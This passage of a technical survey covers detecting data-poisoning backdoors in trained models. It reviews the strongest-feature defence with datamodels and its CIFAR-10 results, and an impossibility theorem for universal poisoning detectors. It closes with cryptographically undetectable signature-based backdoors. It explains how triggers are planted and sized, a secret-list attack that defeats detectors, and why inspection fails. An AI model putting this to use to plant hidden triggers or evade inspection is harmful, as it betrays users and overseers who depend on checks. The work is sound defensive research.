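The formal assumption compares features of equal support. Let p be the number of poisoned examples and α the share of the training set that each model sees, usually one half. An average model then sees αp poisoned examples. The assumption is that, for some δ > 0,

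s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_other(αp) + δ

for every other feature that also has p examples.

Khaddaj and colleagues justify it with the mean value theorem. A model trained without poisoned examples should not respond to the trigger, so g(0) is low. If the attack works, g(p) is high. The function must therefore rise at a rate of at least (g(p) − g(0))/p somewhere between 0 and p.

This reasoning shows that the margin must rise steeply at some k, but the assumption requires a steep rise at k = αp. Suppose that 2,500 poisoned examples raise the margin from −5 to 5, an average gain of 0.004 per example. If the first 250 produce the whole rise, each of them adds 0.04 and the rest add nothing. A model that sees half the dataset sees about 1,250 poisoned examples, and the trigger has no strength there because one more example would not change the margin.

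### Estimating strength with datamodels

Computing a trigger's strength would be easy if the defender knew which examples contained it. But finding those examples is the goal, so the method has to estimate the strength of all possible features at once. Khaddaj and colleagues do this with datamodels, which are linear functions that predict a model's output from which examples it was trained on.

A datamodel for an example z is a list of weights w_z, one for each training example. The sum of the weights for a subset of the training examples predicts the margin on z after training on that subset. Including a training example with a large positive weight tends to raise the margin on z. The defender trains many models on random subsets, records their margins on z, and finds the weights by regression. Doing this for every z in a dataset of n examples gives an n × n table of weights, or 2.5 billion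 numbers for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

The strength of a feature follows from this table. Take a random subset of fixed size and require it to contain one more example with the feature. Each of the p examples with the feature becomes more likely to be in the subset, by 1/p, and each of the n − p others becomes less likely, by 1/(n − p). The predicted margin on z therefore changes by

(mean weight in w_z of the examples with the feature) − (mean weight in w_z of all the others).

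Averaging this difference over all z with the feature gives the estimate of s(αp). Khaddaj and colleagues prove that its error is at most C · √ε · n^(1/4), where ε is a bound on the datamodels' mean squared error and C is a constant. The factor n^(1/4), about 15 for CIFAR-10, appears because the estimate depends on accurate predictions for subsets with exactly αp examples of the feature. These may make up only about one subset in √n, and a datamodel that is accurate on average can be much less accurate on them.

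Training on some poisoned examples helps the model learn the others, so they have large weights in each other's lists and form a block in the table with an unusually high sum. By the recovery lemma, if the trigger's lead δ exceeds 2pC · √ε · n^(1/4), the poisoned set is the only set of p examples that maximises this sum, after a correction for examples that have high weights everywhere.

The condition is demanding because any set of p examples is the support of some yes-or-no function, so the "other features" include some whose support matches the poisoned set except for one example. Suppose that every poisoned example helps every other equally and that all remaining weights are zero. Replacing one of 750 poisoned examples with a clean one then lowers the strength by only about 0.3%, so δ can be no larger than that. Khaddaj and colleagues mention that, ideally, only a restricted class of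 features would count as valid. This would exclude such near-copies, but it again requires a description of natural features. They test their assumptions by experiment instead.

### Searching for the poisoned examples

Finding the set with the highest sum is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. The number of ways to choose 750 images out of 50,000 has almost 1,700 digits. Even a simplified version took a commercial solver several days per instance. The defender also doesn't know p.

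Khaddaj and colleagues therefore use local search. The algorithm starts from a random set of a given size, repeatedly swaps the member and non-member whose exchange increases the sum most, and stops when no swap helps. They run it 1,000 times for each of ten sizes from 10 to 5,120. An example's score is the number of final sets that contain it, with each set weighted by the inverse of its size. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest. The recovery lemma doesn't cover this procedure, since local search can stop at a set far from the best one.

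### The experiments on CIFAR-10

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 in eight settings, training 100,000 copies of a small image network, ResNet-9, for each. Four settings used dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker gives the poisoned images a wrong label, and four used clean-label attacks, in which the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already have the target label. In two of the clean-label settings, the attacker first distorted the images to make them harder to recognise, so that the network would rely more on the trigger.

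AUROC measures how well a score separates poisoned from clean examples. It is the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one, so a useless score has an AUROC of 50% and a perfect one has 100%. In the table, the "known poison" scores are the trigger's strength at each example, calculated using the true list of poisoned examples. The "search" scores come from local search, which doesn't use that list. The last three columns show how often a model correctly classified images containing the trigger, without a defence and after each of two defences.

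| Setting | Attack | Poisoned share | AUROC, known poison | AUROC, search | No defence | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dirty-label | 1.5% | 99.9 | 94.3 | 19.9% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| 2 | Dirty-label | 5% | 60.9 | 92.3* | 12.9% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| 3 | Dirty-label | 1.5% | 98.0 | 74.4 | 49.6% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 4 | Dirty-label | 5% | 97.7 | 80.2 | 10.7% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
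| 5 | Clean-label, distorted | 1.5% | 99.9 | 93.4 | 75.6% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| 6 | Clean-label, distorted | 5% | 99.9 | 93.2 | 41.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| 7 | Clean-label, undistorted | 5% | 97.0 | 91.1 | 71.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| 8 | Clean-label, undistorted | 10% | 98.3 | 95.5 | 52.1% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

\* With models trained on 30% of the data instead of 50%.

The column for known poison supports the strongest-feature assumption in seven of the eight settings, where the AUROC is at least 97%. But a real defender has no list of poisoned examples, and the search scores are lower, between 74.4% and 95.5%. These scores were still good enough to protect the retrained models. In the first setting, accuracy on triggered images rose from 19.9% to 85.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1%.

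Inverse self-paced learning, an earlier defence by Jin and colleagues, did slightly better than the strongest-feature method in the first six settings, reaching 86.2% in the first. It assumes that poisoned examples do not help a model classify clean ones. A clean-label attack can break this assumption, because an undistorted image with the right label is useful for training. The strongest-feature method had its clearest advantage in the last setting, where it reached 84.7% against 71.3%. The best of three defences that look for outliers in a network's internal representations reached only 31.0% in the first setting.

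Part of the method's success comes from removing many images. Khaddaj and colleagues deleted the top 10% of the training set, or 5,000 images, in every setting except the second, where they deleted 20%. The first setting had only 750 poisoned images, so at least 4,250 of the deleted images were clean, a false positive rate of at least 8.6%. The procedure also doesn't check whether an attack took place, so it would delete 10% of the images even from an entirely clean dataset.

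### Saturated triggers

In the second setting, the AUROC with known poison was only 60.9% because the attack was very effective. Models trained on half the data were trained on about 1,250 poisoned images, and adding more no longer changed the output, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on 30% of the data instead, with about 750 poisoned images per model, the AUROC rose to 99.3%.

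The fourth setting had the same share of poisoned images but a different trigger, and its AUROC was 97.7% without any adjustment. The right subset size therefore depends on both the trigger and the number of poisoned examples, and the defender knows neither. Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed the problem by plotting the model's output on images they knew were poisoned. A defender without this knowledge would have to try several subset sizes and train a large batch of models for each.

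A conspicuous trigger is not necessarily a strong one either. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analysed linear classifiers in which the attacker adds a pattern of size t to the poisoned training examples, while the trigger used later has a fixed size. When training minimises the squared error and the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, the model's response to the trigger is approximately

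a·t / (b + c·t²),

where a, b and c are positive and do not depend on t. The response peaks at t = √(b/c), and at three times that size it has fallen to 60% of the peak. As with the support vector machine, a larger pattern needs only a smaller weight. Flynn and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a deep network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. An attacker who enlarges the pattern too far thus weakens the attack, and makes the poisoned examples easier to find by their length.

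### Strong natural features

The strongest feature in a dataset may be a natural one. A rare dog breed, for example, is a strong feature under Khaddaj and colleagues' definition. A search for small groups of examples in which training on some improves the model's predictions on the others could well return the photographs of that breed. Deleting them would make the model worse at recognising the breed but would barely change its average accuracy, so someone checking only that usual measure would miss the damage.

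Whether this counts as a false positive depends on what the defender wants. Someone who wants a model without exploitable shortcuts may want to remove 798 copies of a birthday cake, but deleting every picture with a tennis ball would remove the whole class. A defender who wants to know whether a supplier has tampered with the data learns nothing from either result.

A stronger natural feature is also not always a better trigger, because the attacker may want a particular wrong answer. A natural feature that makes a model answer "tennis ball" is useless to someone who wants a stop sign to be read as a speed limit. That attacker may prefer to plant a trigger of moderate strength, and a defence that finds the strongest feature first may then delete the wrong examples.

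*EX-RAY* (2021) takes the opposite approach and tries to separate planted triggers from natural features in a finished model. It looks for the smallest set of internal features that distinguishes two groups of inputs, and treats a trigger as planted if it relies on different features from those that distinguish the two classes. The method came first in two rounds of TrojAI, a competition to identify backdoored models, and second in another. Its success shows that planted triggers and natural features often differ in practice. An attacker who builds a trigger from the target class's own features would violate the method's assumption that they differ.

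### Cost and cheaper estimates

Khaddaj and colleagues trained 48 ResNet-9 models at a time on 16 graphics processors. Each model took about 40 seconds, so each experimental setting that used 100,000 models took roughly a day. If each model instead occupied one processor for a day, the same procedure would take 100,000 processor-days, or about 274 years on a single processor. *Delta-Influence* (2024), which uses a different method to find poisoned examples, describes this amount of computation as a significant limitation of datamodels.

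Newer methods estimate the influence of training examples without training so many models. *MAGIC* (2025), by Ilyas and Engstrom, works backwards through a single training run to calculate how a small change in the weight of each training example would affect one prediction. The results are almost exact, but each prediction needs its own pass, which takes about as much computation as training. The strongest-feature method needs a prediction for every training example, so CIFAR-10 would require 50,000 passes, which saves little computation compared with training 100,000 models.

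*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes. One pass can measure a weighted combination of many predictions, and a limited number of well-chosen combinations can approximate the whole table. The paper tests the approach on ResNet-9 and CIFAR-10 and on a small language model, but not on poisoned data.

Saturation would be a greater problem for these methods than for datamodels, because these methods measure the effect of a small change around the full training set, where all p poisoned examples are present and a saturated trigger has the least strength. In Khaddaj and colleagues' second setting, half of the poisoned images were enough for the output to level off. A defender would have to train on a smaller random subset and measure the effect around that subset instead.

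Less exact approximations need even less computation, but several of them fail on backdoors even when the defender already has an input that activates the trigger. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), 1% of the training images carried small grid patterns, and the task was to find the images responsible for a triggered prediction. The paper's new method found nearly all of them, while methods based on influence functions, a standard approximation, performed poorly.

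Results for language models are similar. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports tests with 5,000 training examples, 5% of them poisoned. Gradient-based methods did poorly because clean and poisoned examples were so alike, but a method that also used the model's internal representations found almost all the poisoned ones. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) describes two experiments in which TRAK, a popular fast method, did slightly worse than guessing on a conditional backdoor, with AUROCs of 43% and 47%. Replacing datamodels with a fast approximation could therefore make the strongest-feature method practical to run but useless for detecting backdoors.

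### Assumptions that replace strength

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) drops the assumption about strength and assumes instead that an efficient algorithm could learn the rule that determines which inputs activate the backdoor. Given enough inputs labelled according to that rule, a defender can then reconstruct the rule in polynomial time, even if the trigger is weak or looks entirely natural. But few defenders have such labelled inputs before they discover an attack, and the theorem does not apply to rules complex enough to hide a cryptographic function.

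Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, assume that the defender has a few trusted images of each class, 30 by default. They first train a network on the suspect data and record its internal representation of every image. They then approximate each training image's representation as closely as possible with a weighted average of the representations of trusted images from the same class, and subtract this average. The remainder is the part of the representation that the trusted images don't account for.

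An unusual but genuine image also has a large remainder, so a large remainder alone is not evidence of poisoning. Yang and colleagues instead look for a shift in the same direction among many images of a class. If this shift is much larger in one class than in the others, they flag the images farthest along it, using a threshold based on the trusted images. Against twelve attacks on three image datasets, the method caught an average of more than 99.5% of the poisoned examples, with an average false positive rate below 2%. Retraining without the flagged images reduced the attacks' average success rate to less than 1%.

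The tests covered attacks with a success rate above 80% that aimed at a single target class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that natural variation can also produce a common shift, and they rely on the single target class to distinguish the attack. The size of the trusted sample also matters. If 1% of genuine cat photographs show a cat in a hat, a random sample of 30 trusted cats has a 74% chance of including none. The trusted images would then provide no basis for telling whether hats shared by other images were natural or added by an attacker.

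## Why no detector works for every data distribution

Every detector described so far relies on an assumption, for example that the trigger is the strongest feature or that a trusted sample represents the clean data. Pichler and colleagues proved that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. A universal detector, meant to work for any clean data and any attack, does no better than random guessing if infinitely many different training examples are possible. If the number of possible examples is finite but as large as it is for photographs, the detector would need more training examples than anyone could collect.

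### What a universal detector has to achieve

The theorem uses Pichler and colleagues' coin-toss definition of detection. Write P0 for the distribution of clean training examples, Pb for the distribution of poisoned ones and N for the size of the training set. An example includes its label, so Pb can differ from P0 in the inputs, the labels or both. A poisoned training set consists of N draws from the mixture

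P1 = (1 − γ)·P0 + γ·Pb,

where γ is the poisoned share.

Pichler and colleagues fix a set of pairs (P0, Pb) that the defender considers possible. They call a detector α-error if its probability of error is at most α for every pair in the set. Guessing at random gives α = 1/2. Since the error is the average of the false positive rate and the missed detection rate, either rate can be as high as 2α. A detector with α = 0.1 might therefore flag 20% of clean models.

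A detector is universal if the set of pairs it must work on contains essentially all pairs. The defender's assumptions about the data and the attacker determine this set, and stronger assumptions make it smaller and detection easier. A detector that finds yellow squares on stop signs 99% of the time but fails on another pair in the set does not meet the definition for that set.

### Four levels of knowledge

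Pichler and colleagues compare four types of detector, each with more information than the one before.

| Type | What the detector receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and M clean examples |
| 1 | The training set and M clean examples |
| 2 | The training set and the clean distribution P0 |
| 3 | The training set and both distributions, P0 and Pb |

Type 0 is model detection and Type 1 is dataset detection. Types 2 and 3 are idealised because they require knowing P0. That means being able to calculate the exact probability of any example, which nobody can do for photographs.

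A better-informed defender can always imitate a less-informed one, so dataset detection is never harder than model detection. The same reasoning applies to the other types. A defender who knows P0 can draw M clean examples from it, and one who knows Pb can ignore it. So if no Type 2 detector can achieve an error of α, no Type 1 or Type 0 detector can either. Pichler and colleagues prove their impossibility theorem for Type 2, so it also applies to real defenders, whatever the training algorithm and however many clean examples they have.

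### The limit for a detector that knows both distributions

A Type 3 detector only has to decide which of two known distributions produced the training set. The best rule is to calculate the probability of the training set under each distribution and choose the one that makes it more likely. Even with this rule, the earlier bound on the distance between clean and poisoned training sets implies an error of at least

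1/2 − (γN/2)·TV(P0, Pb).

γN is the expected number of poisoned examples. If an attacker poisons 1% of 50,000 examples, γN is 500, and if the distance between P0 and Pb is 0.0002, the error is at least 0.45.

A defender therefore cannot detect every Pb that differs from P0. Suppose that P0 is uniform on the whole numbers from 0 to K, and Pb is uniform on those from 1 to K. Their distance is only 1/(K + 1), so for large K even a Type 3 detector does little better than guessing. Such an attack is also nearly harmless, because training on almost indistinguishable datasets produces almost the same distribution of models.

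Pichler and colleagues therefore consider only pairs with TV(P0, Pb) ≥ 1 − β, where β limits how much the two distributions overlap. This seems to make the defender's task easy. With β = 0.001, there is a set of examples that contains at least 99.9% of poisoned examples and at most 0.1% of clean ones. A Type 3 detector can use this set to flag any training set that contains an example from it. If γ is 0.1, this rule has an error below 3% with only 50 training examples.

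### The impossibility theorem

A Type 2 detector lacks only Pb, but this makes an enormous difference. Write |X| for the size of the alphabet, meaning the number of different examples that could occur. If the alphabet is infinite and β is above 0, the error of a universal Type 2 detector is 1/2. If the alphabet is finite, an α-error detector needs

N ≥ ½·log(2α) + √(¼·(log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1)·log(1/(2α)))

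training examples, where log is the natural logarithm. For a large alphabet this is roughly √(β|X|·log(1/(2α))), so N must grow with the square root of the alphabet size. The bound does not depend on γ, and it holds even if the attacker replaces the whole training set.

The proof constructs an attack. Let P0 give the same probability to each of K possible examples. The attacker draws a secret list of βK examples from P0 and picks every poisoned example at random from that list. The list contains all the poisoned examples but at most a fraction β of the possible clean ones, so the distance between P0 and Pb is at least 1 − β.

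Someone who doesn't know the list can't identify a poisoned example by looking at it alone, because it originally came from P0. The only evidence of poisoning is that some examples occur more often than they should. If the attacker never picks the same entry twice, the training set has exactly the same distribution as a clean one.

How soon repeats appear is the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. Repeats from a list of L entries become likely after roughly √L draws, which explains the square root in the theorem. Pichler and colleagues show that the average error over all possible lists is at least

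½·exp(−N²/(L − N)).

For a list of a million entries, the error is at least 0.495 with 100 training examples and at least 0.18 with 1,000. If N stays fixed while the alphabet and the list grow, the bound approaches 1/2. The attacker in this proof chooses the list at random, without knowing the defender's detector, so keeping the detector secret does not help the defender.

Statisticians already knew of a similar obstacle. According to *Testing Distribution Identity Efficiently* (2009), about √n samples are necessary to distinguish a uniform distribution on n values from one that is uniform on a random half of them.

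However, the attack in the proof is an unusual backdoor. The poisoned examples and their labels come from P0, so they contain no trigger and no label that would be impossible in clean data. The theorem is about whether a defender can tell that the data came from a different distribution, and the attack does not have to make the model misbehave.

Many real attacks would be easier for a Type 2 detector to catch. If every image has exactly one correct label, a mislabelled stop sign has probability zero under P0, so the detector can flag it. But the detector would need the correct label of every possible image, and a defender who had those labels would hardly need to train a classifier. The theorem more closely matches clean-label attacks such as the pasted hats, where each poisoned example could also occur in clean data.

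### The bound for real datasets

With β = 0.001 and α = 0.1, a universal detector for images in the CIFAR-10 format would need at least 10^3697 training images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers with 256 possible levels each, so there are 256^3072 possible images, about 10^7398. Multiplying this by β gives about 10^7395. The minimum number of training images is the square root of that figure times log(1/(2α)), which is about 1.6.

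Pichler and colleagues made the same calculation for other datasets. The table compares some of their results with the size of each dataset.

| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed | Examples in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 10^6.35 | at least about 60 | 150 |
| Adult (census records) | 10^21.86 | at least 10^9 | about 49,000 |
| MNIST (digits), black and white | 2^784 | at least 10^116 | 60,000 for training |
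| MNIST, 256 shades of grey | 256^784 | at least 10^942 | 60,000 for training |
| CIFAR-10 | 256^3072 | at least 10^3697 | 50,000 for training |

Only Iris has enough examples to satisfy the bound. The theorem gives only a necessary number of examples, so a universal detector for Iris may still not exist.

The two MNIST rows show why the exponents do not measure practical difficulty. Converting the digits to black and white lowers the bound by a factor of about 10^826, although a person would find the two versions about equally easy to check. The bound depends on how many images the file format can represent, and nearly all of these look like random static.

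Pichler and colleagues derive a similar bound for input detection by treating the incoming input as one more training example. With an infinite alphabet, the detector's error is at least the probability that a clean input arrives at a clean model or the probability that a triggered input arrives at a backdoored one, whichever is smaller.

### When universal detection is possible

For a small alphabet, a defender who knows P0 can simply count. The detector measures how often each value occurs in the training set and flags the set if these frequencies are at least γ(1 − β)/2 away from P0 in total variation distance. This threshold is half the smallest shift that an attack in the permitted set can cause. Pichler and colleagues prove that the error is at most α if

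N > |X|²·log(2|X|/α) / (2γ²(1 − β)²).

With 10 possible values, γ = 0.1, β = 0 and α = 0.1, about 26,500 training examples are enough. With 100 possible values, the number rises to about 3.8 million.

These numbers are far larger than necessary. When β is 0, clean and poisoned examples never coincide, so a detector that knows P0 can flag any training set containing an example that has probability zero under P0. It never flags a clean set, and it misses a poisoned one only if all N examples are clean, which has probability 0.9^N. With 16 examples, the average error is below 0.1, even if the alphabet is infinite. The impossibility theorem therefore requires some overlap between the two distributions.

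Better tests also exist when the distributions overlap. Diakonikolas, Kane and Nikishkin (2014) report in *Testing Identity of Structured Distributions* that the best known test for comparing an unknown distribution with a known one needs about √n/ε² samples, where n is the number of possible values and ε is twice the total variation distance to be detected. No test can improve on this in general by more than a constant factor, so the square root in the impossibility theorem is the right rate of growth. For 100 values and a poisoned share of 0.1 with no overlap, the formula gives 10/0.2² = 250 samples times that constant, compared with 3.8 million for the simple counting argument.

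Real defenders do not know P0, which makes detection harder. Comparing two unknown distributions takes about n^(2/3) samples when n is large, according to *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016). For greyscale MNIST, this raises the number of samples needed from about 10^944 to about 10^1259.

The lack of overlap also becomes much less useful when only a clean sample is available, rather than P0 itself. Suppose that clean examples are uniform on a secret half of a huge alphabet, and poisoned examples are uniform on the other half. Someone who knows P0 can immediately recognise an example from the wrong half. But for someone with only a clean sample, nearly every training example is new, whether it is clean or poisoned, so they learn nothing until values start to repeat.

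A clean dataset may also differ slightly from the reference for a harmless reason, such as a new camera. A test that must accept small differences and reject larger ones needs on the order of m/log m samples for m possible values, according to *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning* (2020). Ignoring constants and the dependence on the distance, a million values would require tens of thousands of samples, compared with about 1,000 for a test of exact equality.

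### A test that looks in only one direction

Pichler and colleagues illustrate the defender's problem with points in a plane. The clean data form two clusters, one for each label, and the best classifier separates them with a straight line. The detector measures each point's position along one fixed direction, taking its label into account, and compares the resulting histogram with the one expected from clean data.

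An attacker who knows the direction can change the labels and move the points so that this histogram stays the same. In the example, the attacker poisons half of the 150 training points, which changes the line the classifier learns. The test gives a p-value of 0.24, meaning clean data would deviate at least this much 24% of the time, so the detector raises no alarm.

A second histogram, taken in the perpendicular direction, would reveal this attack, because the poisoned points lie about seven standard deviations from the clean ones in that direction once the labels are taken into account. Testing both directions is easy in a plane, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and an attack could also preserve every individual histogram and change only how the coordinates vary together. The example shows that one detector fails against an attacker who knows it, whereas the secret list in the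 proof of the theorem defeats all detectors on average.

### The link to out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a digit classifier. The detector learns only from normal data, just as a backdoor detector learns only from clean data.

The task is learnable for a family of distribution pairs if one algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error as its clean sample grows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the family. Pichler and colleagues apply this definition to whole training sets, so the input to be checked is a set of N examples. They prove that the task is learnable if and only if a Type 1 detector with enough clean data can get arbitrarily close to the error of the best Type 3 detector. For such a family, clean samples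 can replace full knowledge of both P0 and Pb. The result does not cover Type 0 detectors, because training may destroy evidence in the data.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that out-of-distribution detection is not learnable for the family of all data distributions. One obstacle is overlap between normal and out-of-distribution data, because no rule can separate an attacker's photographs of cats in hats from identical genuine ones.

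Even without overlap, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is not always learnable. Fang and colleagues show that, for standard fully connected networks, it is learnable without overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but learnability guarantees success only with enough data, and the amount required may be enormous. Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

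Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtain more encouraging results by letting the required number of clean samples depend on the distribution. A lack of overlap is still not sufficient on its own, but detection becomes learnable if a minimum distance τ separates all clean inputs from all abnormal ones, or if the clean and abnormal distributions do not overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density. If the clean data also lie in a region of known maximum size, a single sample size works for the whole family of distributions.

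In the case with a minimum distance, the detector accepts an input if it lies within τ of some clean example and rejects it otherwise. It never accepts an abnormal input, and with enough clean examples it rejects very few clean inputs.

However, the number of clean examples needed can be enormous. If clean data fill a region with d dimensions, halving τ multiplies the number of examples needed to cover the region by about 2^d. This factor is about 1,000 for d = 10 and about 10^236 for d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. The attacker also influences τ, because a smaller trigger leaves a smaller gap between clean and triggered images.

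### The objection that images are not arbitrary symbols

The impossibility theorem treats each possible image as a symbol unrelated to the others, so two photographs that differ in one pixel count as no more alike than a stop sign and a cat. The theorem also considers the worst case over all distributions, including a uniform one in which almost every "clean" image is random noise. A reasonable objection is that real images are highly structured and that the number 10^3697 has little relevance to them.

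There is good evidence for this structure. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is roughly the number of independent ways in which its examples vary. Photographs of a fixed object, for instance, might vary only in camera position and lighting, even though each has thousands of pixels. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that the intrinsic dimensions of MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and other datasets are much smaller than the number of pixels in each image.

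Even when the intrinsic dimension is small, the defender also has to assume that similar images have similar probabilities. Suppose that clean digits varied in only 10 ways, with 100 distinguishable settings for each, giving 10^20 possible clean digits. A detector that treated them as unrelated symbols would still need about 400 million training examples, according to the theorem with α = 0.1 and β = 0.001.

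Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, show how much these two assumptions help together. A manifold is a smooth, possibly curved surface, such as a sphere in three-dimensional space. Cheng and Xie assume that both distributions have smooth densities on the same d-dimensional manifold, and analyse a test that compares the distances within and between two samples. For the smoothest densities they consider, the test works once the number of samples exceeds a constant times

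Δ^(−(2 + d/4)),

where Δ is the integrated squared difference between the densities. The number of pixels does not appear.

If Δ is 0.1 and the constant is 1, the defender needs about 10,000 samples when d = 8, which is practical, but more than 500,000 when d = 15 and about 10^23 when d = 85. The defender therefore needs a reliable estimate of d, but different estimation methods can give very different results. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), eight methods estimated the dimension of 6,742 MNIST images of the digit 1. Seven of the estimates lay between about 8 and 15, and the eighth was about 85.

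The outlier may be wrong, since the method that produced it also gave about 26 for photographs of a sculpted face, which researchers believe vary in only three ways. The other methods gave between 3.5 and 10 for those photographs. But a defender who used the outlier to estimate the required sample size would reach a different conclusion about whether detection is feasible than one who used the other estimates.

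A union of several manifolds may also describe image data better than a single manifold does. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) finds that common image datasets consist of disconnected pieces, and that in most of these datasets the estimated dimension differs between classes. Cheng and Xie's theorem assumes a connected manifold, so applying it to such data would require extending the theorem or testing each class separately.

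The smoothness assumption also applies to the attacker's data. The secret-list attack violates it by concentrating all the poisoned examples on a limited number of points. A defender might have good reason to believe that natural images are smoothly distributed, but the attacker chooses Pb and may have no reason to keep it smooth.

Simpler kinds of structure also reduce the number of samples needed. Diakonikolas and colleagues study distributions on n ordered values whose histogram consists of t flat pieces. Testing such a distribution takes about √t/ε² samples instead of √n/ε². For a million values and 10 pieces, the number falls by a factor of more than 300. This guarantee also requires the suspect distribution to have the assumed form, and an attacker could violate that assumption by adding a narrow spike.

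The objection is therefore right about the numbers, but it holds only for distributions with a certain structure, so it does not show that a universal detector is possible. The defender has to state that structure and justify it for both the clean data and the attack. Pichler and colleagues likewise say that their theorem does not rule out detectors for specific settings, and they recommend that designers make explicit assumptions about the data or the attacker.

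### Limiting the differences that matter

A defender can also avoid the theorem without restricting the data, by trying to detect only some kinds of difference. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, choose a class F of yes-or-no tests and define the fooling distance between P and Q as

the maximum, over all tests f in F, of |P(f = 1) − Q(f = 1)|.

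If F contains every possible test, this is total variation distance. With a smaller F, the distance excludes differences that no test in F detects, and the defender needs far fewer samples.

The number of samples needed depends on the VC dimension d of F, the size of the largest set of points that tests in F can divide into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. About d/ε² samples are enough to detect a fooling distance above ε, whatever the size of the alphabet.

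A linear classifier divides CIFAR-10 images with a flat boundary. The set of all such tests has a VC dimension of 3,073, so detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 300,000 samples times a constant. These tests cover every direction, and their two-dimensional equivalent would catch the attack that changed only the direction the detector ignored. But flat-boundary tests would usually miss the secret-list attack, because a long random list has almost the same share of examples on each side of any flat boundary as the clean distribution.

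This may be an acceptable loss, because a defender does not need to find every statistical difference. It is hard, though, to choose a class of tests that covers the differences that can create a backdoor. A larger class covers more attacks, and Bun and colleagues point out that polynomially many samples suffice even for the class of all circuits of a fixed polynomial size. However, the test may still take too long to run.

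### Detectors with more information

Other recent results give the defender more information than Pichler and colleagues do. For example, the reconstruction theorem in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* assumes the defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The attacker's training procedure learned the trigger rule from such examples, so the defender can run the same procedure to reconstruct the rule. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because detectors of Types 0 to 2 have no labelled triggers, and the paper treats reconstructing a rule as a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists.

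*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) instead lets the defender choose the training dataset and network architecture. The defender is an authority inspecting a company that supplies trained models. It can train a pool of reference models with the same dataset and architecture, then compare the company's model with them. The method cannot test a service that depends on the company's private data, because the authority could not train the reference models without that data.

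The paper assumes that the attacker's triggers lie outside the clean distribution, on the grounds that an attacker would otherwise not need a backdoor. It acknowledges, however, that experiments cannot cover every possible trigger, and that a better attack than those tested might escape the detector.

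## Backdoors that no efficient test of the weights can find

The impossibility theorem of Pichler and colleagues holds because the detector does not know the attacker's distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues let the detector know exactly how honest and backdoored models are made, and withhold only the attacker's secret key. They prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, every efficient test for backdoors in certain models still does hardly better than guessing.

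Every result of this kind compares backdoored models with a reference distribution of clean models. A simple formula describes this distribution when the weights are random, but nobody has such a formula for the weights of a trained network, and researchers disagree about what to use instead.

### The distinguishing game

Goldwasser and colleagues start with an honest training algorithm, Train, which turns data into a classifier. The attacker has a second algorithm, Backdoor, which returns a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse the classifier's answer on an input by changing the input slightly.

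As in Pichler and colleagues' definition, the detector must guess the result of a fair coin toss, which here decides which of the two algorithms produces the model. Its advantage is

|Pr(it flags a model from Backdoor) − Pr(it flags a model from Train)|.

The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, every efficient test has negligible advantage, meaning that the advantage eventually falls below 1 divided by any polynomial in the size of the problem.

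This is a statement about what happens as the problem grows. It gives no figure for a network of a given size, so a defender can't use it to work out how hard a specific model is to check.

### What queries can reveal

The theorem about black-box access shows that a classifier trained by any algorithm has a backdoored version that no efficient test can tell from the original by sending inputs and reading outputs. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography needs the same assumption.

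The proof relies on digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The backdoored classifier gives the same output as the original unless the input contains a valid signature. A detector that found an input on which the two classifiers differ would therefore have forged a signature, which we assume no efficient algorithm can do.

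Reading the weights does not help anyone find such an input either. But a defender who reads them may notice that the network contains a signature check, which ordinary training is very unlikely to produce. Noticing this would win the game, so Goldwasser and colleagues claim only black-box undetectability for this backdoor. The defender could also use the check to screen incoming inputs, because checking a signature does not require the private key.

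This backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help someone who lacks the key make new ones. A bank that had collected a hundred manipulated loan applications still couldn't make another.

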